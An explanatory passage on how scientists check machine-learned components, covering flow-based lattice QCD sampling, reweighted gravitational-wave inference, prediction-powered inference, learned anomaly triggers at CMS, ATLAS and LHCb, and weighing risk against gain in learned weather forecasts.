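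This works however badly the network has learned. *Machine Learning and Variational Algorithms for Lattice Field Theory* (2021) explains that a better network reduces the number of rejections but does not affect correctness. The network only needs some chance, however small, of proposing every possible configuration, and the design that Albergo and colleagues used ensures this. But the proof applies to a run of unlimited length, and actual runs are finite.

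### A state the network hardly ever proposes

If the true probabilities stay at 0.8 and 0.2 but the network proposes the rarer state only once in 10,000 draws, a run of 1,000 steps that starts in the common state has about a 90% chance of never getting that proposal. In that case, the program accepts all 1,000 proposals, and the physicist sees a perfect acceptance rate even though the answer leaves out a fifth of the probability.

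In the other 10% of runs, the program accepts the rarer state as soon as the network proposes it and then rejects nearly every proposal to leave. It stays there for about 2,500 steps on average, so a run that entered the rarer state at step 400 would probably give it a share of 60%. Over a very long run, the program spends about 10,000 steps in the common state for every 2,500 in the rarer one, which is the correct ratio. The theorem is right, but the program would need hundreds of thousands of steps to get reasonably close to the answer.

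Albergo and colleagues warn that an acceptance rate close to 1 doesn't limit how long the samples stay correlated, and they advise measuring the correlation too. But their measure is based on how often rejections occur in a row, so in a run with no rejections it would be zero, the best possible value.

The training method can make this problem more likely. It minimizes the average of log(q/p) over the network's own proposals, which is convenient because it needs no existing configurations. In the two-state example, a network that proposes both states equally scores 0.223, and one that almost never proposes the rarer state scores 0.222. Lower scores are better, so training would slightly favour the second network.

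Averaging log(p/q) over true configurations instead gives 0.19 for the even network and 1.34 for the other, so the even network is clearly better by this measure. But the average requires true configurations, which usually have to come from a conventional sampler.

A physicist could also detect the problem with a single example of the missing state, from any source, by calculating p/q for it up to the constant Z. The value would be 2,500 times larger than for the common state. Conventional samplers can also miss states. On fine grids, Hybrid Monte Carlo can stay among configurations of one type for a very long time, a problem physicists call topological freezing.

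A result is much easier to check when it is the solution to an equation. Lattice physicists repeatedly solve Dψ = η for the unknown ψ, and some now train a network to transform the equation so that a conventional solver converges faster. Anyone can put the resulting ψ back into the original equation and see whether the two sides match. An average over configurations can't be checked this way, because it also depends on configurations that nobody has sampled.

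### Lattice calculations in 2025 and 2026

Albergo's team tested their method on a simple field in two dimensions, with grids of 6 × 6 to 14 × 14 points. Realistic QCD grids can have about 50 points in each of four dimensions, or over six million points.

*Machine learning for lattice QCD* (Kanwar, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports that as of late 2025 no learned method with an exactness guarantee was the default in large, state-of-the-art calculations. The review is not hostile to such methods, since two of its four authors developed the 2019 one. It gives several reasons. Training takes a lot of computation before it produces the first useful configuration, so it is worthwhile only if physicists need enough configurations. The networks work much better if their design respects the symmetries of QCD, which rules out most standard designs. Lattice programs also run on specialized supercomputer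 software that fits poorly with the usual machine learning tools.

Kanwar and colleagues are still optimistic, and they consider one use already practical at typical QCD scales. Physicists can use a network to help calculate how a result changes when a parameter of the theory changes slightly. The network converts configurations for one value of the parameter into configurations for a nearby value. The two sets then share most of their random fluctuations, which largely cancel when one result is subtracted from the other. This is easier than generating configurations from scratch, because the two distributions are already very similar.

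### Reweighting a network's answer

A program can also keep every proposal and weight each one differently. Astronomers have done this with gravitational waves, the tiny stretching of space that the LIGO and Virgo detectors record when two black holes merge. They want to know which masses, spins, distances and other properties fit a recording.

A physical model predicts the wave that a merger with any proposed set of properties s would produce. A formula for the detector noise then gives the *likelihood* p(data | s), the probability of the recording if s were right. Multiplying this by the *prior* p(s), the probability of s before anyone looked at the data, gives the probability of s given the data, up to a constant. Conventional programs evaluate this product for a long sequence of proposals, which would take several months for each merger with the more detailed of two leading wave models.

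Dax, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, used a network called DINGO, trained on simulated mergers, which typically proposes thousands of property sets in under a minute. They gave each proposal the weight

w = p(data | s) × p(s) / q(s)

where q(s) is the probability with which the network proposes s. Sets that the network proposes too often get small weights, and sets that it proposes too rarely get large ones. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

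Unequal weights make a sample less informative, because a few heavy draws can dominate the average. The *effective sample size* measures this loss:

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

n_eff is n when all n weights are equal, and close to 1 when one draw has nearly all the weight. In the two-state example, 1,000 draws from the even network give 500 weights of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and 500 of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The weighted shares are the correct 80% and 20%, and n_eff is 735, so the *efficiency*, n_eff/n, is 73.5%.

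Dax and colleagues analysed 42 mergers with 100,000 proposals each. The median efficiency was 10.9% with the simpler wave model, equivalent to about 10,900 independent samples, and 4.4% with the more detailed one. Conventional samplers are often about a hundred times less efficient. The analysis usually took less than an hour per merger with the simpler model and about ten hours with the detailed one.

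They also compared DINGO's results for two mergers with those of a standard program. For one, GW151012, DINGO's raw result differed noticeably from the standard one, but reweighting reduced the average discrepancy by a factor of about 13. The remaining discrepancy was smaller than the one between two conventional programs.

### The failures that reweighting flagged

A low efficiency was a useful warning in several cases:

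- GW200129 had an efficiency of 0.1% with one wave model and 0.4% with the other. The recording contains a glitch (a burst of instrument noise), and the black holes' orbit may wobble too strongly for either model to describe well.
- GW200322 had at most 0.1%. It may be only a random fluctuation in the noise.
- When the team gave the network a stretch of data with a glitch and no signal, the efficiency was about 0.001%. With 100,000 draws, this would be a single effective sample, the lowest value possible.
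- The team also altered pure noise until a simpler version of the network gave almost the same answer as for GW150914, the first merger ever detected. The efficiency was 1.48% for the real recording and 0.006% for the fake.

The fake recording is an especially convincing example, because the network's answer alone showed no sign of a problem. But efficiency was sometimes low even when the network's estimates of individual properties were accurate, because it reflects errors in all 15 properties together.

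High efficiency can mislead for the same reason a high acceptance rate can. The table shows three possible outcomes of 1,000 draws in the two-state example, where the rarer state's true probability is 0.2.

| Network | Draws of the rarer state | Estimated probability of the rarer state | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes both states equally | 500 | 0.20 | 735 |
| Proposes the rarer state once in 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
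| Proposes the rarer state once in 10,000 | 1 | 0.71 | 2 |

The run that misses the rarer state has perfect efficiency. The problem is detectable only if the network draws that state, which has about a 10% chance of happening in 1,000 draws.

Dax and colleagues note in their supplement that with few draws, a program may miss a region that the network proposes too rarely, and then it also underestimates its own error. Their 100,000 draws greatly reduce this risk. By the rule of three, the draws have at least a 95% chance of including any given region to which the network gives a probability of 3 in 100,000 or more.

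The team also trained DINGO with the average over true cases, the version of the score that clearly favoured the even network. They could do this because simulated mergers have known properties. The team says this training guarantees coverage, but the guarantee only rules out giving a possible answer a probability of exactly zero, which would make the score infinite. A probability of one in 10,000 adds only a modest penalty. On real recordings, the team found that the network occasionally proposed some regions far too rarely.

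They suggest watching the average weight as the number of draws grows. If it keeps jumping when draws with large weights appear, the result has not settled. For GW151012, they also reweighted a million samples from a conventional program and got almost exactly the same average weight. They admit that this test was not fully independent.

### Measuring a random part

Both methods so far need a formula that can score any proposed answer. No formula gives the probability that a galaxy is a spiral, but volunteers can look at some of the galaxies. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine a few careful measurements with many predictions. A scientist labels everything with the model, measures a random part conventionally, and calculates

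estimate = average prediction + average of (measured − predicted)

The second average, over the measured cases only, corrects the model's bias. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the difference estimator. Prediction-powered inference extends the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, and works with any model.

Suppose a model predicts, for each of 10,000 galaxies, the share of volunteers who would call it a spiral, and the predictions average 0.30. Astronomers have volunteers judge 200 galaxies chosen at random. Their votes are on average 0.04 above the model's predictions, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.2. The corrected estimate is 0.34. If the predictions themselves have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error is

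√( 0.2²/200 + 0.4²/10,000 ) ≈ 0.015

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 0.31 to 0.37, which excludes the uncorrected 0.30. If the votes also have a standard deviation of 0.4, an estimate from the 200 measurements alone would have a standard error of 0.028. Adding the model's predictions nearly halves that error. Without them, the astronomers would have needed to measure about 740 galaxies to get the same precision.

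Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 measured cases. Labelling a billion more galaxies would lower the standard error only from 0.0147 to 0.0141. The size of a catalogue is therefore a poor guide to the precision of an average computed from it.

The benefit also depends on how well the model predicts the votes. Subtracting predictions unrelated to the votes would only add noise and raise the standard error to 0.04. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) adjusts how much the estimate relies on the predictions, so that a useless model has hardly any influence.

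The basic method also requires a model that was not trained on the measured cases, since training on them would be a form of data leakage and would make the correction too small. Scientists with few measurements could use half for training and half for the correction. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) uses all the measurements for both training and correction, and reports narrower and more stable intervals than splitting them does.

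Lattice physicists use the same formula when a quantity takes a long time to compute. They train a network to approximate the quantity, apply the network to every configuration, and correct the average with exact calculations on a few. The correction is statistically sound, but Kanwar and colleagues report that the few attempts in full-scale QCD typically saved about 20% of the computing effort, which they consider too little to justify the human work involved.

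### Why the correction can survive distribution shift

For any set of cases, the average true value equals the average prediction plus the average of the true value minus the prediction. This holds even if the model wasn't trained on such cases. If the measured cases are a random sample of the new data, their average difference estimates the model's bias on that data. A shift in the data may increase the bias or widen the confidence interval, but the method still works.

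Prediction-powered inference uses measured cases to correct the average prediction, and it fails if those cases come from the old data. Suppose that votes averaged 0.04 above the predictions with an old camera, but would average 0.10 below them with a new one. If predictions for the new images average 0.30, the right answer is 0.20, but the old correction gives 0.34 and increases the error from 0.10 to 0.14. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025), which addresses a problem with no measurements from the new population, rejects the method for this reason.

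Zoobot's users could use the 3,500 test galaxies to correct an average over galaxies that the team selected in the same way. With an error of about 10 percentage points per galaxy, the correction would be uncertain by only about 0.2 points. But they can't use the test galaxies to correct an average over the 184,395 fainter or smaller galaxies in the second catalogue. For that, volunteers would have to judge a random sample of those fainter or smaller galaxies, and a few hundred might be enough.

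The sample doesn't have to be uniform, provided the scientists know how they chose it. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) covers designs that measure some kinds of cases more often than others. Astronomers could measure a larger share of the faint galaxies than of the bright ones and weight the results accordingly, as with the random reruns of emulator analyses.

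Rare cases can still make the estimate wrong. Suppose that 999 stellar flares in 1,000 release one unit of energy and the other releases 1,000 units, while a model predicts one unit for all of them. The true average is about 2. A random sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing no large flare, in which case the estimate is 1.0 with a standard error of zero. The estimated share of spiral galaxies is less vulnerable to this problem. A share must lie between 0 and 1, so a class that makes up one galaxy in 1,000 can change the overall share by at most 0.001.

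The correction also applies only to the average. It doesn't reveal which of the 10,000 labels are wrong, so it is little help to someone looking for a single unusual galaxy.

### Biased labels in later analyses

Hogg and Villar warn that astronomers often skip the correction and use a model's labels as if they were measurements. They demonstrate the danger with artificial data in which stars further from the centre of a galaxy tend to be younger. They trained a network on 4,096 stars to predict each star's age from an artificial spectrum that contained only a little information about age. They checked the network on 2,048 more stars and then used it to label another 100,000.

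All three groups came from the same distribution, and the check showed no strong bias. But the plot of average predicted age against distance from the centre was wrong at both ends by about 30 standard errors. The 4,096 training stars gave a less precise answer that was consistent with the truth.

A simpler case shows how this can happen. Half of the stars are near the centre and are 12 billion years old, and the other half are near the edge and are 2 billion years old. In each group, half of the spectra reveal the star's age and the rest contain no information about it. For the uninformative spectra, predicting the mean age of 7 billion years gives the smallest average squared error. The average prediction is then 9.5 billion years for central stars and 4.5 billion years for outer stars, so the catalogue shows only half of the true age difference.

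The usual check would find nothing wrong. Stars predicted to be 2 or 12 billion years old are that old, and stars predicted to be 7 billion years old are that old on average. Each prediction is the best available for that star, and the bias appears only when someone averages the predictions by location. Labelling more stars shrinks the error bars without reducing the bias, so the wrong answer looks increasingly certain.

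A single correction for the whole catalogue would not help, even if the astronomers calculated it from a measured sample. The predictions are 2.5 too low at the centre and 2.5 too high at the edge, so the average correction is zero. The astronomers need a separate correction for each region, and enough measured stars in each to calculate it. This is why Angelopoulos and colleagues derive the correction from the quantity the scientist wants to estimate.

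Hogg and Villar doubt that such corrections are generally possible, because there are rarely enough held-out measurements to determine the bias accurately. Their own example partly supports this. It has about 49 times fewer held-out stars (2,048) than labelled ones, so a bias of 30 standard errors in the catalogue would be at most about four standard errors in the held-out set. That is enough to notice the bias but leaves the correction rather uncertain.

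They advise anyone who wants the relation between age and distance to use the training stars alone. This is right in the simpler case, where all the central stars have the same age and measuring one gives the age of the others. The advice is too cautious when a model can tell apart the members of a group, as with the 200 measured galaxies, where the predictions nearly halved the uncertainty. However, astronomers often have labels only for the brightest or most easily observed objects, and then neither the training set nor a correction based on it represents the rest.

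Hogg and Villar would prefer models that output likelihoods, because a predicted age combines information from the star's spectrum with the typical ages in the training set. An average over 100,000 predictions includes that influence 100,000 times. The reweighted gravitational-wave results also contain a prior, but it is written down, so a later analysis can divide it out, which is hard to do when the prior is hidden in a network's weights.

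### What the conventional process has to provide

All these methods rely on a conventional process to check the learned component, so that process has to be correct. In lattice calculations the action defines the theory on the grid, so the target is certain. The gravitational-wave likelihood is less secure, because it assumes a wave model and well-behaved noise. The low efficiency for GW200129 was a warning sign. But if the wave model left out an effect that looked like a slightly different spin, the network and the likelihood would be wrong in the same way, and the efficiency could be high. Similarly, correcting galaxy labels with volunteers' votes makes the labels agree with the volunteers on average, even where the volunteers are wrong.

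The conventional process also has to be practical to run on enough cases. Each of DINGO's 100,000 proposals needs a likelihood calculation, so the full analysis takes up to ten hours even though the network answers in under a minute. A galaxy survey can easily make two hundred careful classifications, but repeating an analysis two hundred times with full cosmological simulations in place of an emulator is not feasible.

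Finally, scientists must be able to apply the conventional process to the new data. Nobody can measure a random sample of the weather in 2100, so scientists can correct a climate emulator only towards another simulation. Physicists can check a random sample of the collisions that a collider trigger discarded only if they arranged to save that sample.

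## What if rejected data can never be recovered?

Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) can't re-examine a collision that the trigger rejected, as an astronomer who doubts one of Zoobot's labels can re-examine the galaxy, because the detector's electronics overwrite the measurements within microseconds. As Vami points out in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (2026), a trigger built entirely around signatures that physicists anticipated limits every later analysis. A learned trigger might catch some collisions with unanticipated signatures, but nobody can go back and count the ones it missed.

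### The first four microseconds

CMS, one of the LHC's two large general-purpose detectors, surrounds a point where bunches of protons cross 40 million times a second. Physicists call the record of one crossing an *event*. Gerlach, Kauffman and Mallampalli (2025) report in *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* that the first selection stage, the Level-1 trigger, has 3.8 microseconds to decide whether to keep each event, and keeps about 100,000 a second. Because a new crossing happens every 25 nanoseconds, about 150 events await a decision at any moment. The trigger's algorithms run on FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure for a particular calculation. Software then examines the surviving events more thoroughly. Traczyk reports in *Smarter decisions at the speed of collisions* that about one event in 20,000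 reaches storage.

In 2024, the Level-1 trigger combined 141 conventional algorithms, and an event passed if any of them accepted it, according to the CMS Collaboration's *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (2026). A typical algorithm sets a minimum for a quantity such as H_T, the sum of the sideways momentum of each jet (spray of particles) in an event.

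Anyone can read a conventional trigger rule and work out what it discards, but the discarded data still can't be recovered. Gerlach and colleagues note that general-purpose rules need high thresholds to limit the rate of recorded events, so they miss new physics that produces only low-energy particles. Physicists know that conventional triggers have always lost such events.

### Scoring unusual events

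CMS added two learned algorithms to the list, AXOL1TL in May 2024 and CICADA that October, according to slides by Quinnan (2024). Both rely on an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then rebuilds the input from them as closely as possible. The CMS team trained them on *zero-bias* events, which CMS collects by saving everything for short periods, with no trigger selection (Zipper, 2024). Nearly all of these events are ordinary, so the network becomes good at rebuilding ordinary events, and a large error suggests that an event is unusual.

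Suppose ordinary events contain two jets of equal momentum, and a network can keep only one number per event. A network that keeps the average rebuilds ordinary events such as (50, 50) perfectly, but it turns (50, 10) into (30, 30), a squared error of 20² + 20² = 800. A network that keeps the first momentum and copies it also rebuilds every ordinary event perfectly, but it turns (50, 10) into (50, 50), a squared error of 40² = 1,600. If only events with errors above 1,000 are saved, the copying network saves (50, 10) and the averaging network discards it, although no test on ordinary events could distinguish them. Both would also discard (500, 500), because they rebuild it perfectly, even if no jets that energetic had ever occurred before. A high error therefore means that a particular network rebuilds the event badly, which is only loosely the same as the event being strange.

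AXOL1TL works on objects that the trigger has already reconstructed: up to four electrons or photons, four muons and ten jets, plus any missing momentum, which can indicate that a particle escaped undetected. Its training also pulls the compressed numbers for ordinary events towards zero, so the version that CMS ran in 2024 skipped the rebuilding step and used the sum of the squares of those numbers as the score.

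CICADA works on rawer data from the calorimeters, the detector layers that absorb particles and measure their energy. Its input is an 18 × 14 grid of energy deposits, and its score comes from the average squared error over the 252 cells. The autoencoder has about 300,000 adjustable numbers, too many for the chip, so the team trained a "student" network with about 10,000 to predict the autoencoder's score directly from the grid. On the chips, AXOL1TL and CICADA take 50 to 80 nanoseconds per event.

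The student emulates the autoencoder and can fail as other emulators do. Zero-bias events get low scores, so a student trained on them alone would have no examples of high scores. Its builders therefore add events that they know will score highly. In Gerlach and colleagues' tests of new student designs, these were events with top quarks. One very compact design reproduced the scores of ordinary events reasonably well but did poorly on the top-quark events, probably because it had too few high-scoring examples to learn from. Vami's statement that no signal hypothesis enters at any stage is true of the autoencoder, but somebody has to choose the student's high-scoring examples.

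### What the learned triggers kept

In 2024 the two algorithms selected more than four billion events. Almost 740 million of them, fewer than a fifth, were events that no other Level-1 algorithm would have kept. According to Vami, these unique events account for less than 1% of the total Level-1 rate. *Realtime Anomaly Detection in the CMS Experiment* (2024) reports that CMS sent AXOL1TL's events mainly to its "scouting" stream, which stores many events in reduced detail.

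A learned component is fairly safe here because any one algorithm can save an event. AXOL1TL and CICADA can't remove anything that the conventional triggers accept, so a bad score mostly wastes storage. CMS could have used that capacity to lower a conventional threshold slightly, but the learned triggers account for under 1% of the rate, so they would have to be nearly useless for that to matter much.

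CMS switched to a fifth version of AXOL1TL in 2025. Giacalone (2026), in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation*, explains that this version has an extra network to extract features and goes back to the rebuilding error as its score:

score = Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

where xᵢ is an input and xᵢ′ its rebuilt value. CMS compared the versions by *efficiency*, the share of a signal's events that a trigger keeps, on simulated signals from several theories of new physics. At the same rate, the fifth version was more efficient than the fourth for most of these signals. At its medium setting it was also more efficient than a conventional H_T trigger, while accepting fewer events overall.

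Those are good results, but every signal in the comparison came from an existing theory. The new version could be worse on a signal outside the list, and the comparison wouldn't show it. A team that uses such benchmarks to choose between versions also brings some of the theorists' expectations back into an algorithm that was supposed to work without them.

ATLAS, the other general-purpose detector, has an anomaly trigger called GELATO, and its physicists have been much more cautious with the rate. When Giacalone reviewed it in May 2026, GELATO was accepting one event a second at Level 1 and one every ten seconds after the software stage, and the team was working towards 500 and 10 a second. CMS passes its anomaly events straight through the software stage, as slides by Pearkes (2025) show, whereas ATLAS puts them through a second autoencoder. At the target rates, that second network would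 discard 98% of what the first selects. ATLAS has limited storage, but this arrangement does let a learned component discard data, though only data that GELATO itself had selected.

### Checks without a known target

CMS ran AXOL1TL in a test crate before using it to select events. *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* describes the crate as a copy of the final decision system that gets the same inputs but can't trigger the readout. The team could see how often the algorithm would fire and whether it was fast enough, without risking data. They couldn't examine most of the events it picked, because CMS saved those only if another trigger also accepted them.

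The conventional triggers kept running after the algorithm went live, so for events that both accept, physicists can compare the anomaly score with everything else they know about the event. But these events are a poor guide to the 740 million that no other Level-1 algorithm accepted. Dylan Rankin, an ATLAS physicist whom Traczyk quotes, expects that a discovery with an anomaly trigger will need entirely new analysis techniques.

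CMS stores zero-bias events whatever their score, so they include events the trigger would otherwise reject. Physicists can use them to measure how often the algorithm accepts an event, to estimate the average properties of rejected events, much as with the correction from a measured subsample, and to detect drift. The CMS Collaboration acknowledges that scores change with the detector's response and with pileup, the number of collisions in a single crossing, so the team has to monitor the algorithms continuously and retrain them from time to time.

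In the meantime, CMS controls the rate with a set of thresholds from "very loose" to "very tight". This protects the rest of the experiment from too many events, but the kinds of events selected can change even when the rate stays steady. If heavier pileup raised the scores of crowded but ordinary events, a tighter threshold would restore the old rate by rejecting less crowded and possibly more unusual ones.

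Random samples like these hardly ever include a very rare event. If CMS stored 100 random events a second, a particle that appears in one crossing in a billion would show up in the sample about once every 116 days of nonstop running.

CMS also checked whether known particles appear in the selected data. When a particle decays into two muons, physicists can calculate its mass from their momenta, so a known particle shows up as a peak in a plot of muon-pair masses. AXOL1TL's events have clear peaks for the J/ψ and the Z boson, although nobody had given the algorithm any masses. Compared with zero-bias data, the rarer and heavier Z stands out more than the J/ψ.

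This is good evidence that the algorithm isn't just collecting detector noise. Vami also concludes that it concentrates on "exactly the events a physicist would consider interesting". That is too strong, because a simple preference for energetic events could also favour the Z. Both particles are familiar, so the peaks don't show how the algorithm would treat a particle that leaves a different kind of trace.

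CMS has run a tougher version of this test on stored data. Its physicists applied a related anomaly-detection method to jets and found the top quark without labelling any examples of it. From the inputs that had most influenced the score, they worked out that the anomaly had a mass of about 173 GeV (a unit of mass in particle physics), contained a b quark and split into three parts. These are the properties of the top quark. If the method had failed, they could have improved it and run it again on the same jets, which isn't possible with events that a trigger has discarded.

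The last check is to archive the exact network. Hogg and Villar made this a condition for using learned triggers, and *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics* (Gonski, Ott and colleagues, 2026) lists model preservation as a need that many applications share. A physicist who thinks of a new particle in 2035 can simulate how it would look in the 2024 detector, run the simulated events through the archived network and calculate what fraction it would have kept. The particle's absence from the stored data is strong evidence against it if that fraction is 60%, but means very little if it is 0.1%.

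This check works better than any other for a signal that nobody had imagined when CMS took the data, but it depends on the simulation. CMS reports performance separately for real and simulated zero-bias events because the two differ, and the physicist in 2035 will have only simulated examples of the new particle. The archive also has to include every version, with the dates when each one ran. AXOL1TL alone had reached its fifth version by 2025.

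### Why energetic events score highly

The CMS Collaboration acknowledges that both of its algorithms prefer events with many jets, high H_T and a lot of missing momentum, which the conventional triggers typically collect anyway. In *DECADE*, Clarke Hall and Konstantinidis (2025) explain that this happens because the number of ordinary events falls steeply as momentum rises, so energetic events are rare in the training data and tend to get high scores. But slides by Quinnan (2025) show a dip in AXOL1TL's selection where energetic two-jet events are so abundant that they no longer look anomalous.

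Clarke Hall and Konstantinidis propose to judge each event against others of similar momentum. Let x stand for the quantities that the conventional triggers use and y for the anomaly score. A second model, made of decision trees, estimates the threshold Y(x) that a fixed share q of ordinary events with that x would exceed:

P( y > Y(x), given x ) = q

The trigger then keeps an event if y − Y(x) is positive. Suppose one ordinary event in 200 scores above 3 at low momentum and above 9 at high momentum. A single threshold of 8 discards a low-momentum event that scores 5, although it is stranger than 99.5% of ordinary events at similar momentum. With the correction, its score becomes 5 − 3 = 2, so the trigger keeps it. A high-momentum event that scores 8.5 drops to −0.5 and is rejected, but a conventional trigger will often save it anyway.

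They tested the method on simulated collisions, with one conventional trigger for jets and one for photons. They set the anomaly trigger to add 1,350 unique events a second. Without the correction, it had to accept 1,620 events a second to reach that number, so 83% of its selection was unique. With the correction, it needed only 1,420, so 95% was unique. The corrected trigger also kept many more low-mass photon pairs, particularly those without jets, but slightly fewer events with several jets and high H_T.

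The estimated extra delay on a chip is 8 nanoseconds, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. But the study used cleaner and more precise measurements than a real trigger has, and Clarke Hall and Konstantinidis present it only as a proof of principle. The overlap is also much worse in practice than in their simulation, since at least one of the 141 conventional algorithms also selected over 80% of the events that the CMS algorithms selected in 2024. The correction evens out only the share of *ordinary* events that the trigger accepts at each momentum. If the autoencoder rebuilds a new particle's events well, they will still score low compared with other events at similar momentum, and the trigger will discard them.

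### LHCb's constrained networks

LHCb, a detector that specializes in particles containing b or c quarks, relies on learned selections for much more than extra events. Before its latest run it removed the hardware stage, and software now processes all 30 million crossings a second in two steps. The SMARTHEP Network's *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) warns that learned models can fail in unforeseen ways because there are so many events and live data may differ from training data. It lists building physical knowledge into the models as one research direction that may help.

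LHCb has done this with its *topological triggers*, whose output takes up most of the second step's bandwidth. They look for b-hadrons, particles that contain a b quark and typically fly about a centimetre before they decay. The triggers search for two or three tracks that start from a common point some distance from the collision. Simple cuts remove the obvious background, and a small network trained on simulated decays scores the rest. LHCb used decision trees for this in earlier runs, so the network replaced another learned component.

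The network has two guaranteed properties, which Delaney, Schulte and colleagues describe in *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system*. One is a bounded slope. During training, the program keeps the weights in each layer small enough that, for any single input,

change in score ≤ λ × change in input

λ, called a Lipschitz constant, was 1.75 in LHCb's published test. If a calibration error shifts one rescaled input by 0.02, the score moves by at most 0.035, so only candidates within 0.035 of the threshold can switch between "keep" and "discard". The team knows this limit in advance and can choose λ to suit the detector's resolution.

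The other property is a fixed direction of response. The design, which comes from Kitouni, Nolte and Williams, starts with a network g whose slope in every input lies between −λ and λ, and adds λ times each input that should only ever raise the score:

f(x) = g(x) + λ (x₁ + x₂ + …)

The slope of f in those inputs lies between 0 and 2λ, so the limit for a calibration error in one of them is twice as large. If two candidates are otherwise identical, the one with more momentum can never score lower, even at momenta far above any in the training data. Retraining with a different random seed gives a different g, but the property holds for every seed. This removes some of the freedom that let the models in D'Amour and colleagues' experiments behave so differently on new data.

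Both guarantees are limited. A bounded slope limits how fast the score can change, but it doesn't ensure that the score was right to begin with, and a large shift in the detector could still change the score a lot. The fixed direction applies only to some inputs. According to a summary published with *Development of the Topological Trigger for LHCb Run 3* (Schulte, Delaney and colleagues), a longer flight distance can only raise the score, but flight distance is unconstrained in Delaney and colleagues' list of inputs. For the two-track trigger, the fixed direction covers four of the nine inputs: three measures of momentum and one of how far the tracks miss the collision point.

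Delaney and colleagues tested the two-track network on simulated decays of a kind they had left out of training. It kept more of the particles that had flown unusually far than an unconstrained network of the same size did, and it did about as well on the rest. Its efficiency still dropped at very long distances. They explain that the guarantee holds only if the other inputs stay the same, and at those distances the other inputs can look much more like background. A real new particle would probably differ from a b-hadron in several inputs at once.

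False tracks, which the software pieces together from unrelated signals, often appear to have very high momentum, but the constraint prevents the network from lowering a candidate's score for that reason. Neither property helps with a particle that decays only into photons, because it leaves no charged tracks and so gives the network no candidate to score.

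## How do scientists weigh the risk against the gains?

Physicists at the LHC use learned triggers although discarded events are lost for good, because they expect to gain more than they lose. Scientists in other fields make similar judgements, often without writing them down, but the arithmetic is short. Suppose a learned component gains g on each ordinary case, compared with the conventional process, and loses L on each of a fraction p of unusual ones. Using it alone pays on average if

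(1 − p) g > p L

With p = 0.001 and g = 1, the left side is 0.999. The component is worth using if L is 500, which makes the right side 0.5, but not if L is 2,000, which makes it 2.

Tested cases usually give a good estimate of g, the gain on ordinary cases, because nearly all of them are ordinary, but a poor estimate of p, the probability of a serious failure. By the rule of three, if 10,000 cases produce no serious failure, p could still be as high as about 0.0003 at 95% confidence, and this bound applies to later cases only if they come from the same distribution. Tested cases provide hardly any information about L, the loss from a serious failure, because an ordinary score gives the same weight to errors in forecasting a hurricane and drizzle, and because the loss depends on what people do with the forecast.

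Running both systems costs more but limits the loss. Let c be the cost per case of keeping the conventional process running, and r the share of the loss that scientists avoid because they have it. The average gain is then

(1 − p) g − c − (1 − r) p L

With c = 0.5, r = 0.8 and L = 2,000, this comes to a net gain of about 0.1 per case, while the learned component alone would lose about 1. With L = 500, the component alone does slightly better, gaining 0.5 per case against 0.4. The value of r is the weakest assumption, because scientists avoid a loss only if they notice that the two systems disagree and can tell which one is right.

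### How much evidence is enough?

Philosophers use the term *inductive risk* for the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. That decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. To use Rudner's examples, most people would want far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

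If a component has had no serious failures in n tests, the rate of serious failures, p, could still be about 3/n. Under the decision rule, its users can therefore be fairly confident that its gains outweigh the risk only if n is larger than about 3L/g. They need about 6,000 tests without a serious failure if L = 2,000 and g = 1, and about three million if L = 1,000,000 and g is the same. A test record that is long enough for one use of a model can therefore be far too short for another.

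Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and leave the decision to the people who know what they stand to lose. Weather forecasters do something close to this. If they forecast a 20% chance of flooding, a farmer and a dam operator can reasonably respond differently.

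Somebody still has to decide whether the 20% is right. Rudner had already raised this problem, and it matters a lot for learned models because tests provide the least evidence about their probabilities for the rarest events. Many learned components also act without reporting any probability to a user. A trigger, for example, has to keep or discard each event, so its builders choose the balance between the two kinds of error when they set the threshold.

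### Learned and physics-based forecasts side by side

ECMWF's learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), has run as an official product beside the physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) since 25 February 2025 (ECMWF, 2025). An ensemble version followed on 1 July. ECMWF (2025) reported that it beat leading physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures, ran over ten times faster and used about 1,000 times less energy. But its grid points are about 31 km apart, compared with 9 km for the physics-based ensemble, and ECMWF called the latter indispensable for fine detail and for processes that link the atmosphere to the rest of the Earth system.

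ECMWF gives forecasters more specific advice in its online guide, *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*. The learned ensemble generally beats conventional forecasts on temperature extremes, but it makes some windstorms weaker than the IFS does. In very mountainous areas such as the Andes, it can produce wildly unrealistic values at levels below the ground. A forecaster with both systems can rely more on the learned one for a heatwave and check the physics-based one more closely for a windstorm.

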